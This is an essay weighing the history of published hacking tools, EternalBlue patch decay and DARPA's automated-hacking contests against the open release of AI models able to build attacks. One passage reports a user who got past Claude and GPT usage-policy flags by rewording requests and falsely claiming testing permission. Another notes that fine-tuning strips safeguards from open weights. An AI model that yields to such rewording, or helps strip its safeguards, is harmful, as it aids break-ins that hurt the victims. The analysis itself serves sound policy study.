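# Single-purpose exploits and general-purpose AI models: does the cybersecurity precedent for open release still hold?

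## Exploits, open models and the argument from precedent

People who work in computer security are unusually open about methods of attack. A researcher who finds a weakness in a program normally warns the company that makes it, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the details, sometimes with code that demonstrates the weakness. Toolkits for breaking into computers are free to download, and the professionals who test companies' defences use many of the same ones as criminals. People in the field have argued about these practices for decades but have mostly kept them.

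Some people who favour the open release of AI models treat that history as a precedent. They argue that if publishing attack tools turned out well, publishing capable models should too. The comparison mattered little until 2026, because models were poor at hacking. In April of that year the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in operating systems and internet infrastructure and turn them into working attacks without expert guidance. Anthropic gave it only to a limited number of companies, according to Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). In August the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it too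 can build complete attacks on its own. The dispute is over whether the history of published attack tools applies to models like these.

### A flaw, an exploit and a patch

A *vulnerability*, or flaw, is an error in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. An *exploit* is code or a procedure that takes advantage of one particular vulnerability, such as a web page built to use a mistake in a browser's code to read files on a visitor's computer. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) demonstrated an attack of this kind on Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users, in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Loading the page exposed a visitor's files and saved passwords, with no click or download.

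The vulnerability is a *zero-day* while the browser's maker has issued no fix, usually because it does not know about the mistake. Once the maker finds out, its programmers write a *patch*, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. The patch protects a computer only after it is installed, which takes time. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, develops the browser in public, so outsiders can see a fix in the code before the update reaches users. That interval is the *patch gap*. Many computers install the update automatically when it is released. Others get it later because an office tests every update first or the user keeps postponing it. Some machines never get a patch. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, from Schneier on Security, gives the example of internet-connected devices, many of which have no security team to update them and some of which nobody can patch.

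An exploit loses its use one machine at a time, as each is updated. At first it works against everyone who runs the browser. Some weeks later it works only against people who are slow to update, and after some years only against neglected equipment, though there may be a great deal of that. It is fair to say that an exploit "expires", as long as the word means this gradual decline.

### Open-weight and closed models

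A model's *weights* are the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Training produces them at great expense. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights on its own servers and charges customers to send the model requests and get answers back. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) counts Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM among the open-weight families, and Claude and GPT among the closed ones.

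"Open-weight" means less than "open source", a term that also covers the data and code needed to rebuild the model. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source AI requires. But the weights are enough for misuse, because anyone who has them can remove the developer's safeguards by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new data). A licence may forbid this, but developers can do little to enforce one, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out.

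The practical difference for an attacker is that the developer of a closed model can refuse requests, log them and close the account. Joshua Saxe, a security practitioner, argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the logs were a serious deterrent, because an intruder discovered months later would already have given the developer a record of their methods and targets. Running a downloaded model creates no such record. Saxe estimates that running GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, takes eight high-end Nvidia chips, and expects that fine-tuning it to accept any request would be trivial.

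Closed models' safeguards have been easier to get around than this contrast suggests. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. Over more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request, insisted that he had permission to test the system, and carried on. Criminal hacking and authorised testing look the same in a chat. The developer of a closed model can still respond afterwards by tightening the safeguards or cutting off the user, but Z.ai can do neither for copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

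Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones, though not by much. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of cyber skills kept by the research group Epoch AI, and places GLM-5.3 where the best closed models were six to seven months earlier.

### The precedent argument

In brief, the precedent argument is that attackers would get the tools anyway, that defenders learn from them, and that secrecy gives poor protection. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, found that AI researchers used all three points to justify publishing text generators after OpenAI held back its model GPT-2 in 2019. The researchers had borrowed these points from computer security, where each depends on a specific mechanism.

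Attackers would get the tools anyway, because software has a steady supply of flaws and finding one is usually much easier than making a scientific discovery. A capable intruder may well already know the published flaw, or another just as useful. In that case, publication adds little to what attackers could already do. The publisher is responsible only for the harm that publication adds, which is called the *marginal risk*.

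Publishing an exploit helps defenders because they cannot fix a flaw they do not know about. The fix then takes little effort by the standards of most dangerous technologies. Shevlane and Dafoe write that programmers can often produce a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the vulnerability completely, and that automatic updates deliver it to users. If the flaw is in a website, the maker changes the code once and every user is protected immediately.

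Secrecy protects widely used software poorly because some of the many people who handle it will notice its flaws whether or not anyone publishes them. AI may be making secrecy even less effective. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that AI systems are getting better at working out what a program does from its compiled form, so companies gain less than they used to by hiding their source code. Hugging Face's business includes hosting open models, which gives it an interest in this conclusion, but the observation does not depend on that interest.

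Saxe draws the historical lesson most confidently. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* he lists the fights over encryption in the 1990s, then Metasploit (a free toolkit of exploits), fuzzing (automated bug-hunting) and Kali Linux (a ready-made system for security testers). Each time, he writes, people feared that the technology would arm attackers, and those who expected defenders to gain won the argument because they were right. The essay is about access to a closed model that its developer monitors, so it does not by itself make a case for open weights. His *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) urges more open-weight releases too, partly because he thinks it risky for American companies to abandon that market.

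Not everyone in security reads the history as Saxe does. Patrick Fussell, who runs simulated attacks for IBM's clients, describes two long-standing camps in IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*. One holds that publishing attack tools makes attacks easier for criminals. Mimikatz, for example, a free tool, became a staple of state-sponsored break-ins almost as soon as it appeared. The other holds that defenders need the tools and that serious adversaries will manage without them. Fussell thinks sharing has usually been worth it, with some care about the audience. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about net effects that nobody can check, because we can't observe the same decades without Metasploit.

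Shevlane and Dafoe accept the favourable view of disclosure in software but doubt that it carries over to AI. They argue that publication helps defence where a good fix exists and can be distributed easily, which isn't the case in many fields. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from any ordinary key to one of its locks. The remedy was to stop using master keys, a change that had to be made separately in each building worldwide. Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to look more like the lock problem, because a cloned voice on the telephone exploits people's habits, which can't be updated automatically as software can.

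That objection is much weaker when applied to a model that breaks into computers, because such a model exploits ordinary software flaws, and a patch can fix each one. Setting the precedent aside for these models requires a different reason.

### The difference argument

The reason critics give concerns the tool itself. Written out as premises, the difference argument runs:

1. A released exploit expires when its flaw is fixed.
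2. A general model does not expire, because it finds new flaws.
3. It changes its behaviour when it is blocked.
4. It replaces skilled human labour and works faster than defenders respond.
5. Its release cannot be undone.

Therefore the record of published exploits does not support releasing such a model.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that exploits expire and models last. Publishing an exploit shows the software's maker which flaw to patch, and the exploit becomes less useful once the flaw is patched. A model isn't tied to any particular flaw. Mozilla could patch everything a model found in Firefox last month, and the model would be just as able to search the code that Mozilla writes next month. A model can also make use of the patches themselves. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 worked backwards from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, at a cost of about $1,000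 in computing. Still, the second premise is empirical and could turn out to be false. If defenders run the same models over their code first, and if this shrinks the supply of findable flaws, a model of fixed ability will slowly expire as well.

The third premise, adaptation, distinguishes a model from a script. An exploit written for one version of a program fails on another version and stops. A model running as an *agent*, meaning it issues commands, reads the results and chooses its next step, can try something else. A person with a toolkit can do the same, so adaptation matters mainly because it no longer requires that person. The third premise therefore depends on the fourth.

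Six years ago, Fussell writes, someone who read about a new technique still had to set up a lab, work through failures and practise, which gave defenders time to respond. The man in Addis Ababa skipped most of that. He gave vague instructions, and the model looked for weaknesses, wrote the exploit code and collected the data. This bears directly on the claim that attackers would get the tools anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a piece of published knowledge but not to produce it. Very few attackers could train a frontier model, so if a great many can use one, the zone is very wide. The Addis Ababa case involved closed models, so it shows what such a model can do for a low-skilled operator, but not what an open release adds. Uren thinks that by June 2026 a locally run open-weight model would have served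 the man equally well. The same premise also includes a claim about speed, which needs separate evidence because a tool can be cheap and easy to use and still leave defenders time to react.

There is little dispute about the facts behind the fifth and last premise. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button", and De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, argues that the developer's loss of control makes many standard security measures ineffective. But nobody can recall a published exploit either. Copies stay on the internet indefinitely, and they do little harm to anyone with up-to-date software. Irreversibility is dangerous only when the thing released stays useful, which is what the second premise asserts, so the fifth premise is much weaker if the second is false.

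One weakness of the argument is that it compares a general model with a single exploit. Saxe's precedents include Metasploit, which holds many exploits, and fuzzing, which finds new flaws, so critics have to show that models differ from those tools too.

### Difference, advantage and restriction

Even if all five premises hold, they show only that one argument for releasing capable models fails, not that releasing them does more harm than good. Much of the public debate overlooks this by conflating three claims, each of which can be true without the next: that AI models differ in kind from past attack tools, that the difference favours attackers, and that developers or governments should therefore restrict release.

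Saxe accepts that AI models differ greatly from earlier security tools but denies that the difference favours attackers. He hopes that companies might eventually run a hundred AI agents for every human security engineer, which no earlier tool made possible. He thinks defenders stand to gain more from this because they outnumber attackers, own far more computing power, and can check their software before anyone else sees it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reports that openness in ordinary software often favours defence, but tentatively concludes that the balance probably shifts towards offence as AI models grow more capable. A laboratory test in which a model builds an exploit unaided cannot settle this disagreement, because a defender could have run the same model.

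Some people who accept that open models help attackers still oppose restricting them, or decline to support restrictions. Uren grants that open-weight models speed up the work of expert attackers, but he calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and thinks governments should focus on tightening security. Saxe regarded GLM-5.2 as an emergency and concluded that defenders needed wider access to the best models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts that anyone can retrain a downloaded model to hack and doubts that open weights can last in the long term, but stays neutral on banning them now. Openness also has benefits outside security, such as economic growth and scientific progress. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left these out of their framework, but noted that they might justify a publication that makes misuse worse.

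The case for banning open release depends partly on how much it helps attackers. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that an open-weight Mythos in April would have led to more incidents, but would have accelerated existing risk rather than caused a step change. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely stood by this, though he admitted he was nervous about it. Someone who shares his estimate can accept that open release helps attackers and still think it helps them too little to justify a ban.

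People can also want restrictions without believing that AI models are different from earlier attack tools. Those in Fussell's first camp, who think that publishing attack tools has always armed criminals, can accept the comparison with Metasploit and see it as a reason to restrict AI models.

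## How a released exploit loses its use

The first premise of the difference argument is that a released exploit expires once its flaw has a fix. A patch protects only the machines that have it, so it matters how fast the number of exposed machines falls and how much damage attackers do in the meantime. The Windows exploit EternalBlue is a good test because much of its history is public, from its years as a government secret to the last few thousand machines on the open internet where it still worked.

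### The secret years

The US National Security Agency (NSA) used EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows network file sharing, for more than five years before Microsoft knew about the flaw. Former employees quoted in Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out* recalled that some officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. The agency told Microsoft only after someone had stolen the exploit, according to The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017). Schneier objects in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* that the agency's silence left critical infrastructure running the same software at risk.

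Five years of secrecy is not unusual. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, got access to a private collection of more than 200 vulnerabilities dating from 2002 to 2016, of which 40% were still unknown to the public. According to Federal Times, they found that a zero-day lasted 6.9 years on average before it became public, and that building a working exploit for one took a median of 22 days. About three weeks of work could therefore produce an exploit that was useful for years, provided the owner kept it secret.

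Ablon and Bogart also studied how often a second party finds the same flaw, and Threatpost's *Zero Days Have Staying Power* describes the odds as slim. This weakens one part of the precedent argument, the claim that publication adds little because attackers probably know the published flaw already. That claim requires rediscovery to be common. Publication might still add little if a capable attacker knows a different flaw that works just as well, and nothing in RAND's results contradicts that. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* concludes that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws live long enough, officials reviewing the NSA's stockpile in good faith would rarely vote to disclose a flaw.

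RAND's method probably understates rediscovery, though. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) compared private data with public data, so it would have missed a flaw that a second government found and also kept secret. It also cautions that its results apply only to similar collections. The data predate AI models that search code. When many people run the same few models over the same software, they will presumably find the same flaws more often, which affects whether defenders can find them first.

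### From patch to outbreak

Microsoft released its patch on 14 March 2017. Its notice, *MS17-010* (2017), warned that the most severe flaw could let an attacker run code on someone else's server.

Users can be exposed at this stage for two reasons. The first is the patch gap, the period when outsiders can read a fix that has not yet reached users, as in the Firefox experiment. The second is that owners take time to install an available update. This delay made EternalBlue so damaging. There was practically no patch gap in that case, because Microsoft does not develop Windows in public and outsiders saw the fix when customers did.

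In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. Experts and former intelligence officials predicted in CyberScoop's *The leaked NSA hacking tool that will wreak havoc for years* that it would cause problems for a long time. The first big problem came on 12 May, 59 days after the patch, when the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to spread from machine to machine. WannaCry was ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), and a security researcher activated its kill switch that evening. A second worm, NotPetya, used the same exploit on 27 June.

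In England's National Health Service (NHS), for example, machines were still exposed two months after the patch. The National Audit Office found that the service's IT body had sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to patch. WannaCry still affected at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services, and five hospitals diverted ambulances, according to The Independent's *Health Department told to 'get its act together' after NHS hack report*. Every infected organisation was running unpatched Windows or a version that Microsoft no longer supported. The government had asked trusts to move off Windows XP by April 2015. But it had no formal way to check whether they had complied, according to *Cyber attack hit more than a third of trusts* from HFMA, the association for NHS finance staff.

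The order of events is awkward for people who defend publishing exploits. Microsoft learned of the flaw and issued a patch, and its customers had about a month to install it before the exploit became public. Researchers follow roughly this order in responsible disclosure, although here it resulted from a theft, and a researcher would more likely have published a demonstration than a finished attack tool. Both outbreaks still happened. Nobody outside the NSA can say what harm EternalBlue did while it was secret, but the worst known damage came when a patch already existed and anyone could download the exploit.

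After that the number of exposed machines fell, slowly at first. In July 2017 people scanned their own networks with a free tool, and one host in nine was still vulnerable, according to Security Affairs' *Eternal Blues scanner allowed to find 50,000 EternalBlue-vulnerable host*. *Two years after WannaCry, a million computers remain at risk* (Dissent, 2019) relayed a count of about a million vulnerable devices on the open internet, with an upper estimate of 1.7 million. By July 2022, *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya* (Kopriva, 2022) reported only 5,565, some of them probably decoys set up by researchers. If the last two searches counted the same thing, which they may not have, the number halved about every five months between them.

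Counts like these also leave out machines inside company networks, which outsiders cannot see. Three years after the leak, the security researcher Bob Rudis said in Dark Reading's *EternalBlue Longevity Underscores Patching Problem* that the exploit still worked "way too well" once an attacker was inside. More than 100 sources were using it every day. Trend Micro's *Putting the Eternal in EternalBlue* reported that security products still detected WannaCry more often in the first half of 2019 than all other ransomware combined. These detections show how widely WannaCry was circulating but are weak evidence of how much harm it did.

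### A formula for the decline

A simple formula describes the general pattern. Let f be the share of machines that never get the patch. Let h be the half-life of the rest, meaning the time in which half of those still waiting install it. The share still exposed at time t after the patch is then

S(t) = f + (1 − f) × 2^(−t/h)

As an illustration, suppose a million machines are exposed when a patch comes out. 10% of them never get the patch, and among the rest, half of those still unpatched get it every 14 days. After two weeks 550,000 machines are exposed, made up of the 100,000 that will never get the patch and half of the other 900,000. The number falls to 325,000 after four weeks and to 156,000 after eight weeks, which is about the time between Microsoft's patch and WannaCry. After six months nearly every machine still exposed is one that will never get the patch, so the number barely falls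 any further.

Faster patching helps early on. With a half-life of seven days, only 156,000 machines would be exposed at four weeks, but 100,000 would still be exposed after a year. Getting below that requires a smaller f, which means replacing old equipment or finding somebody to take responsibility for it.

### How fast organisations actually patch

The largest recent set of measurements comes from Qualys, a company that sells vulnerability scanning. *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) tracks flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, in which the American cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws that attackers have used. These are only about one in 200 of all flaws, but they are the ones for which exploits matter. The paper draws on about a billion records, each concerning one flaw on one machine, and gives the share still open at intervals after CISA listed the flaw.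 The table compares the two latest years with the illustration above.

| Days | Illustration (f = 10%, h = 14 days) | Measured, Nov 2023–Oct 2024 | Measured, Nov 2024–Oct 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 73.6% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 32.5% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 11.0% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 10.0% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 10.0% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

The illustration is close to the latest figures for the first month but much too optimistic at three months, because the formula assumes a constant half-life. If 9% is the share that never gets patched, the rest of the open share had a half-life of about 18 days between day 7 and day 28, about 54 days between day 28 and day 91, and about 65 days over the following three months. Presumably the half-life grew because the organisations that patch quickly drop out of the count first, leaving the slow ones. Even the 9% is not strictly a never-patched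 share, since the open share was still falling at the end of the year, by 0.7 percentage points in the last 84 days.

These figures measure time from when CISA lists a flaw, not from when the patch comes out. In the latest year, owners had fixed 12% of cases before the listing, according to Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. The listing tends to come soon after a flaw is published. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that the median gap fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. Qualys sells automated patching and so has a reason to call the current approach broken, but that does not obviously bias the counts. A bigger limitation is that the data come only from organisations that scan their machines. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying updates within two weeks.

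Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the telecommunications company's yearly study of break-ins, combines these data with figures from more than 13,000 organisations. It found that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the listed flaws on their systems, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Qualys reports a median of nine days, but it times each machine separately and includes only those that were eventually patched, whereas Verizon's figure runs until the organisation has patched its last affected machine. An intruder usually needs only one unpatched machine to get in, so 43 days is the better guide to how long an exploit stays useful against a given organisation.

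Patching got worse in 2025. Organisations closed more cases than ever before, but the number of cases rose by 78% in a year, from 296 million to 527 million. In each of the last four years, 60% to 70% of cases were still open after a week, despite new tools and government pressure. Verizon's analysts suggest that this may be close to a limit for any process in which people have to test and approve each change. If they are right, how long an exploit stays useful depends partly on how many other flaws defenders have to fix at the same time. A model that finds flaws in bulk would then keep existing exploits useful for longer by giving defenders more to fix.

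Equipment connected directly to the internet follows a different curve. Kopriva (2025), in *How quickly do we patch?*, tracked listed flaws for 30 months using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. For most flaws, the number of vulnerable systems fell in a roughly straight line and then slowly levelled out, without the fast initial drop the formula predicts. Sharp drops usually happened because owners had retired an old product. For example, the number of vulnerable Exchange email servers fell steeply in the weeks after Microsoft stopped supporting the 2013 version. Shodan detects only some of the listed flaws and sometimes misreports whether a system has the patch, so the shape of the curve is more reliable than the counts. That shape suggests that some exploits stop being useful mainly because the hardware or software they work on goes out of use.

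### Weaknesses that no patch removes

The flaws discussed so far are ones a software maker can fix by changing its code. Attackers also get in through weaknesses of design or configuration, such as a weak password, an account with more permissions than its user needs, or a file-sharing service open to the internet. In these cases the software is working as built or configured, so there may be no mistake for a patch to correct. Each organisation has to find and change its own settings, much as each building in Shevlane and Dafoe's example had to replace its own master-key system.

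Weak passwords and excessive permissions take longer to fix. Verizon looked at the cloud accounts of companies that supply other companies and found that half of these problems were still there after almost eight months. Half of the missing second login steps, which are easier to recognise and correct, were fixed in about a month, though about a third of cases lingered. Excessive permissions are hard to fix partly because they are hard to identify in a system with thousands of settings. These weaknesses matter because stolen or misused login details played a part in 39% of the breaches in Verizon's data. A tool that tries common passwords does not depend on a single flaw, so a software maker's update does not make it useless. The first premise therefore covers only exploits in the strict sense, not everything that security researchers have published.

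Configuration can also protect an unpatched machine. The National Audit Office concluded that better management of internet-facing firewalls would have protected NHS organisations against WannaCry even where they had not patched Windows. Similarly, attackers cannot reach some of the machines that Qualys counts as open, because a firewall or another control blocks them. The measured curves therefore overstate how many machines an exploit would work on, though nobody has measured by how much.

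### What an old exploit is still good for

Attackers keep using old exploits for years. Verizon's analysts examined 991 listed flaws for which they could detect attacks in the previous twelve months. Attackers targeted nearly half of these flaws almost every day, and 80% of that group dated from before 2024, so defenders had had plenty of time to patch them.

Once attackers stop exploiting a flaw, however, they usually don't come back to it. The chance that they will use it again in the next 30 days falls by about half after a month without attacks, by half again at 90 days, and by half once more at around nine months. Verizon attributes this to attackers' limited capacity to build exploits and keep searching for vulnerable machines. If so, an exploit can fall out of use while it would still work on some machines, because attacking them is no longer worth anyone's time. Murphy and Stone think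 that many poorly defended organisations have been relying on this, and that AI will make them worth attacking. Automation could therefore bring some exploits back into use even though the number of vulnerable machines has not grown.

"Inert once fixed" is therefore too strong, but a weaker version of the premise holds. An exploit loses its targets quickly where owners patch promptly and very slowly elsewhere, and it can do enormous damage in the meantime. It gains no new targets except the occasional machine that someone sets up with old software. In 2019 an attacker using only EternalBlue could still target about a million devices on the open internet. By July 2022 only a few thousand were left there, plus whatever remained inside company networks, and the exploit did not work on any machine that had the patch.

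## Scanners, exploit frameworks and fuzzers: general tools before AI models

EternalBlue is a useful example for critics of open release because it relied on one flaw and became less effective as people fixed it. Advocates of openness can reply that Saxe's precedents, such as Metasploit and fuzzing, do not depend on any one flaw. If those tools are a fair comparison for an AI model, the argument that AI models are different is much weaker. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how general the older tools were, what made them stop working, and how much of an attack users still had to carry out themselves.

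### SATAN

In April 1995 two programmers, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema, gave away a program called SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. The user entered the name of a machine or a whole network and chose a light, normal or heavy scan. SATAN contacted each machine, identified the services it offered, and listed any weaknesses with advice on fixing them. In *A Look at SATAN*, written for the US Department of Energy's incident response team, Fisher (1995) judged it considerably more powerful than similar existing scanners. SATAN also ran in a web browser, so people could use it by pointing and clicking.

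The release drew fierce criticism. One newspaper compared it to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes", as quoted in Brown's *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* (1995). Farmer lost his job as head of network security at Silicon Graphics over it. He recalled in Farrow's *Interview with Dan Farmer* (2014) that a vice president and some lawyers had told him to release SATAN only to the company's customers, turn it into a company product, drop the release, or leave, and he left. Anthropic chose roughly the first of these options for Mythos Preview.

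Researchers had already published every flaw that SATAN looked for. But Brown wrote that the information was scattered and that in practice only dedicated administrators knew where to find it. The CERT Coordination Center (1995), an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, examined a copy before the release. It concluded that an easy-to-use, widely available scanner raised the threat to sites that had not fixed the known flaws, and warned that people might add break-in code to it. CERT was judging marginal risk, because the flaws were already public but many more people could now find them. CERT also told administrators how to prepare, and within two days of the release Fisher's team had a program that detected SATAN's scans.

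Two days after SATAN's release, Klaus (1995) joked in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* that the internet had survived the "hordes of hackers". It was too soon to judge, and Klaus had written a rival scanner. Farmer also said, in 2014, that the internet had survived. But he had admitted at the time that the release would do "serious damage to some people", according to Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN*, and nobody appears to have counted the people harmed.

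Pessimists Archive offers the episode as a lesson for the debate over Mythos. Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, also sees the security industry repeating an old pattern of overreaction, although he calls the model "legitimately impressive". The reactions to SATAN and Mythos are more alike than the tools themselves. SATAN checked for about a dozen known weaknesses, and once an administrator had dealt with them, it had nothing left to report unless somebody wrote a new check.

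### Metasploit and Mimikatz

Unlike a scanner, Metasploit, which H. D. Moore first released in 2003, carries out break-ins. It stores many exploits in a common format. The user picks one that suits the target and chooses what to run on the machine after the break-in. In his essay for IBM, Fussell writes that Metasploit gave people in security a shared way of reasoning about exploits.

Each exploit in Metasploit loses its targets as people patch their systems, just as EternalBlue did. The toolkit as a whole stays useful only because skilled people keep adding exploits for newer flaws. A model that finds flaws itself does not need those contributors.

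Mimikatz, which extracts login details from Windows computers, stays useful for a different reason. Much of what it exploits is a design choice rather than a mistake, because Windows is built to let people sign in once and then reach other machines. Microsoft has added protections, but they help only organisations that run newer versions of Windows and turn the protections on. Some of the weaknesses on SATAN's list also came from design. Fisher wrote that the standard way of sharing files between Unix machines checked identity poorly, and that this was "not an easy problem to fix".

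Mimikatz is also narrow in other ways. It works only on Windows, and the user normally needs administrator rights on a machine before it is much use. An intruder has to gain that access by other means, and then decide whose login is worth stealing.

### How a fuzzer finds unknown flaws

With all three of these tools, somebody had to understand a weakness before the tool could look for it or use it. A fuzzer does not need that. The best-known example is AFL, which Michal Zalewski released free in 2013. It is a *coverage-guided* fuzzer, meaning that it keeps track of which parts of a program each input reaches. It works like this:

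1. A programmer writes a *harness*, a short piece of code that passes inputs to the part of the program under test. The programmer also builds the program with extra code that records which parts run, and usually with a *sanitizer*, which stops the program as soon as it misuses memory.
2. The fuzzer starts with a few ordinary inputs, such as small image files. These are the *seeds*.
3. It copies a seed and changes the copy at random, for instance by altering a few bytes or deleting a section.
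4. It runs the program on the altered copy and records which code ran.
5. If the copy reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a new seed. Otherwise it throws the copy away. Then it returns to step 3.
6. Whenever the program crashes or hangs, the fuzzer saves the input responsible so that somebody can investigate.

Step 5 makes the method far more efficient than random guessing. Suppose the program reaches a flaw only if the input begins with four particular bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, so random guessing would take about 256⁴ attempts on average, or 4.3 billion. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte lets the input reach a little more code, so the fuzzer keeps that input and builds on it. If the input is only four bytes long and the fuzzer changes one of them at random each time, it needs about 4 × 256 attempts for each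 byte, or roughly 4,000 in total, which takes a fast fuzzer seconds.

Fuzzers get stuck if the program in the same example compares all four bytes in one operation, because a partly correct guess then reaches no new code and the fuzzer again needs billions of attempts. Compressed data, text patterns and complicated file formats cause the same problem. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran ordinary fuzzers on 63 flaws that competition organisers had planted in real software. The fuzzers found 34 of them. They found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, partly because the Java inputs had to follow stricter rules.

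A fuzzer may run faulty code without triggering the flaw, because the flaw may appear only with certain values. VentureBeat reports that fuzzers had run one piece of the video software FFmpeg five million times without triggering a 16-year-old flaw in it that Mythos Preview later found.

A patch does not make a fuzzer obsolete, because a fuzzer does not work from a fixed list of flaws. A patch can even help it find more. In one Java program that Zhang and colleagues tested, a flaw that repeatedly made the program hang stopped the fuzzer from reaching two others. Fixing the first flaw would have let the fuzzer reach them. A fuzzer eventually finds fewer and fewer flaws in code that never changes, but programmers keep writing new code.

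AFL is therefore the hardest historical case for the difference argument. Anyone can download it, it finds unknown flaws in a wide range of software, and nobody can recall it. Someone who thinks a model should be withheld just because it can't be recalled after release has to say whether Zalewski should have withheld AFL.

### The DARPA competitions

A fuzzer leaves a lot of work to people. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, has run two competitions for machines that do more of that work on their own. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016, seven machines competed for almost ten hours. According to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), they had to find flaws in software that nobody had analysed before, patch their own copies and attack their opponents' copies.

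A system called Mayhem won the $2 million first prize. Brumley, who runs the company that built it, reports in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018) that fuzzing found 67% of its bugs and *symbolic execution* found the rest. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out which values would send the program down a particular path. It often got Mayhem past a difficult check, and the fuzzer then found the bug.

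In a separate study, Brumley's group ran Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a free operating system. It produced 2.6 million crashes, which came from 13,875 new bugs, and turned 250 of those bugs into exploits that gave the attacker a command line. Each exploit cost about $21. Mayhem became a commercial product, but the team that came third in 2016 published the whole source code of its system. So ten years ago, people could already download a system that found flaws and built exploits.

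That machine was much more limited than this suggests. The contest used simplified programs on what *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on a later competition system, calls a "contrived computer architecture". Brumley adds that a machine like Mayhem looks only for the types of flaw its designers programmed it to find, whereas people invent new ones. Mayhem later played against 14 human teams at the hacking conference DEF CON and came last, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555, though it was ahead of some teams for two of the three days.

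DARPA's second competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025. It added language models and moved to real open-source software. In the final, the teams' seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

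Zhang and colleagues' comparison with ordinary fuzzers gives a rough idea of what the language models contributed. The systems found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzers had missed. The other 32 flaws were within reach of ordinary fuzzing. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system had a recent code change to examine, which indicated roughly where to look. The models could also work out a file format by reading the source code, or produce an input that would survive compression, where random changes fail. None of the systems solved the cases that required several steps of encryption.

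For each flaw, the 2025 systems had to supply an input that made the program fail and, if possible, a patch, which earned up to three times as many points as the input. They did not attack anyone. People would still need to check the patches, because experts judged about a sixth of the winning team's and about a fifth of the runner-up's to be wrong.

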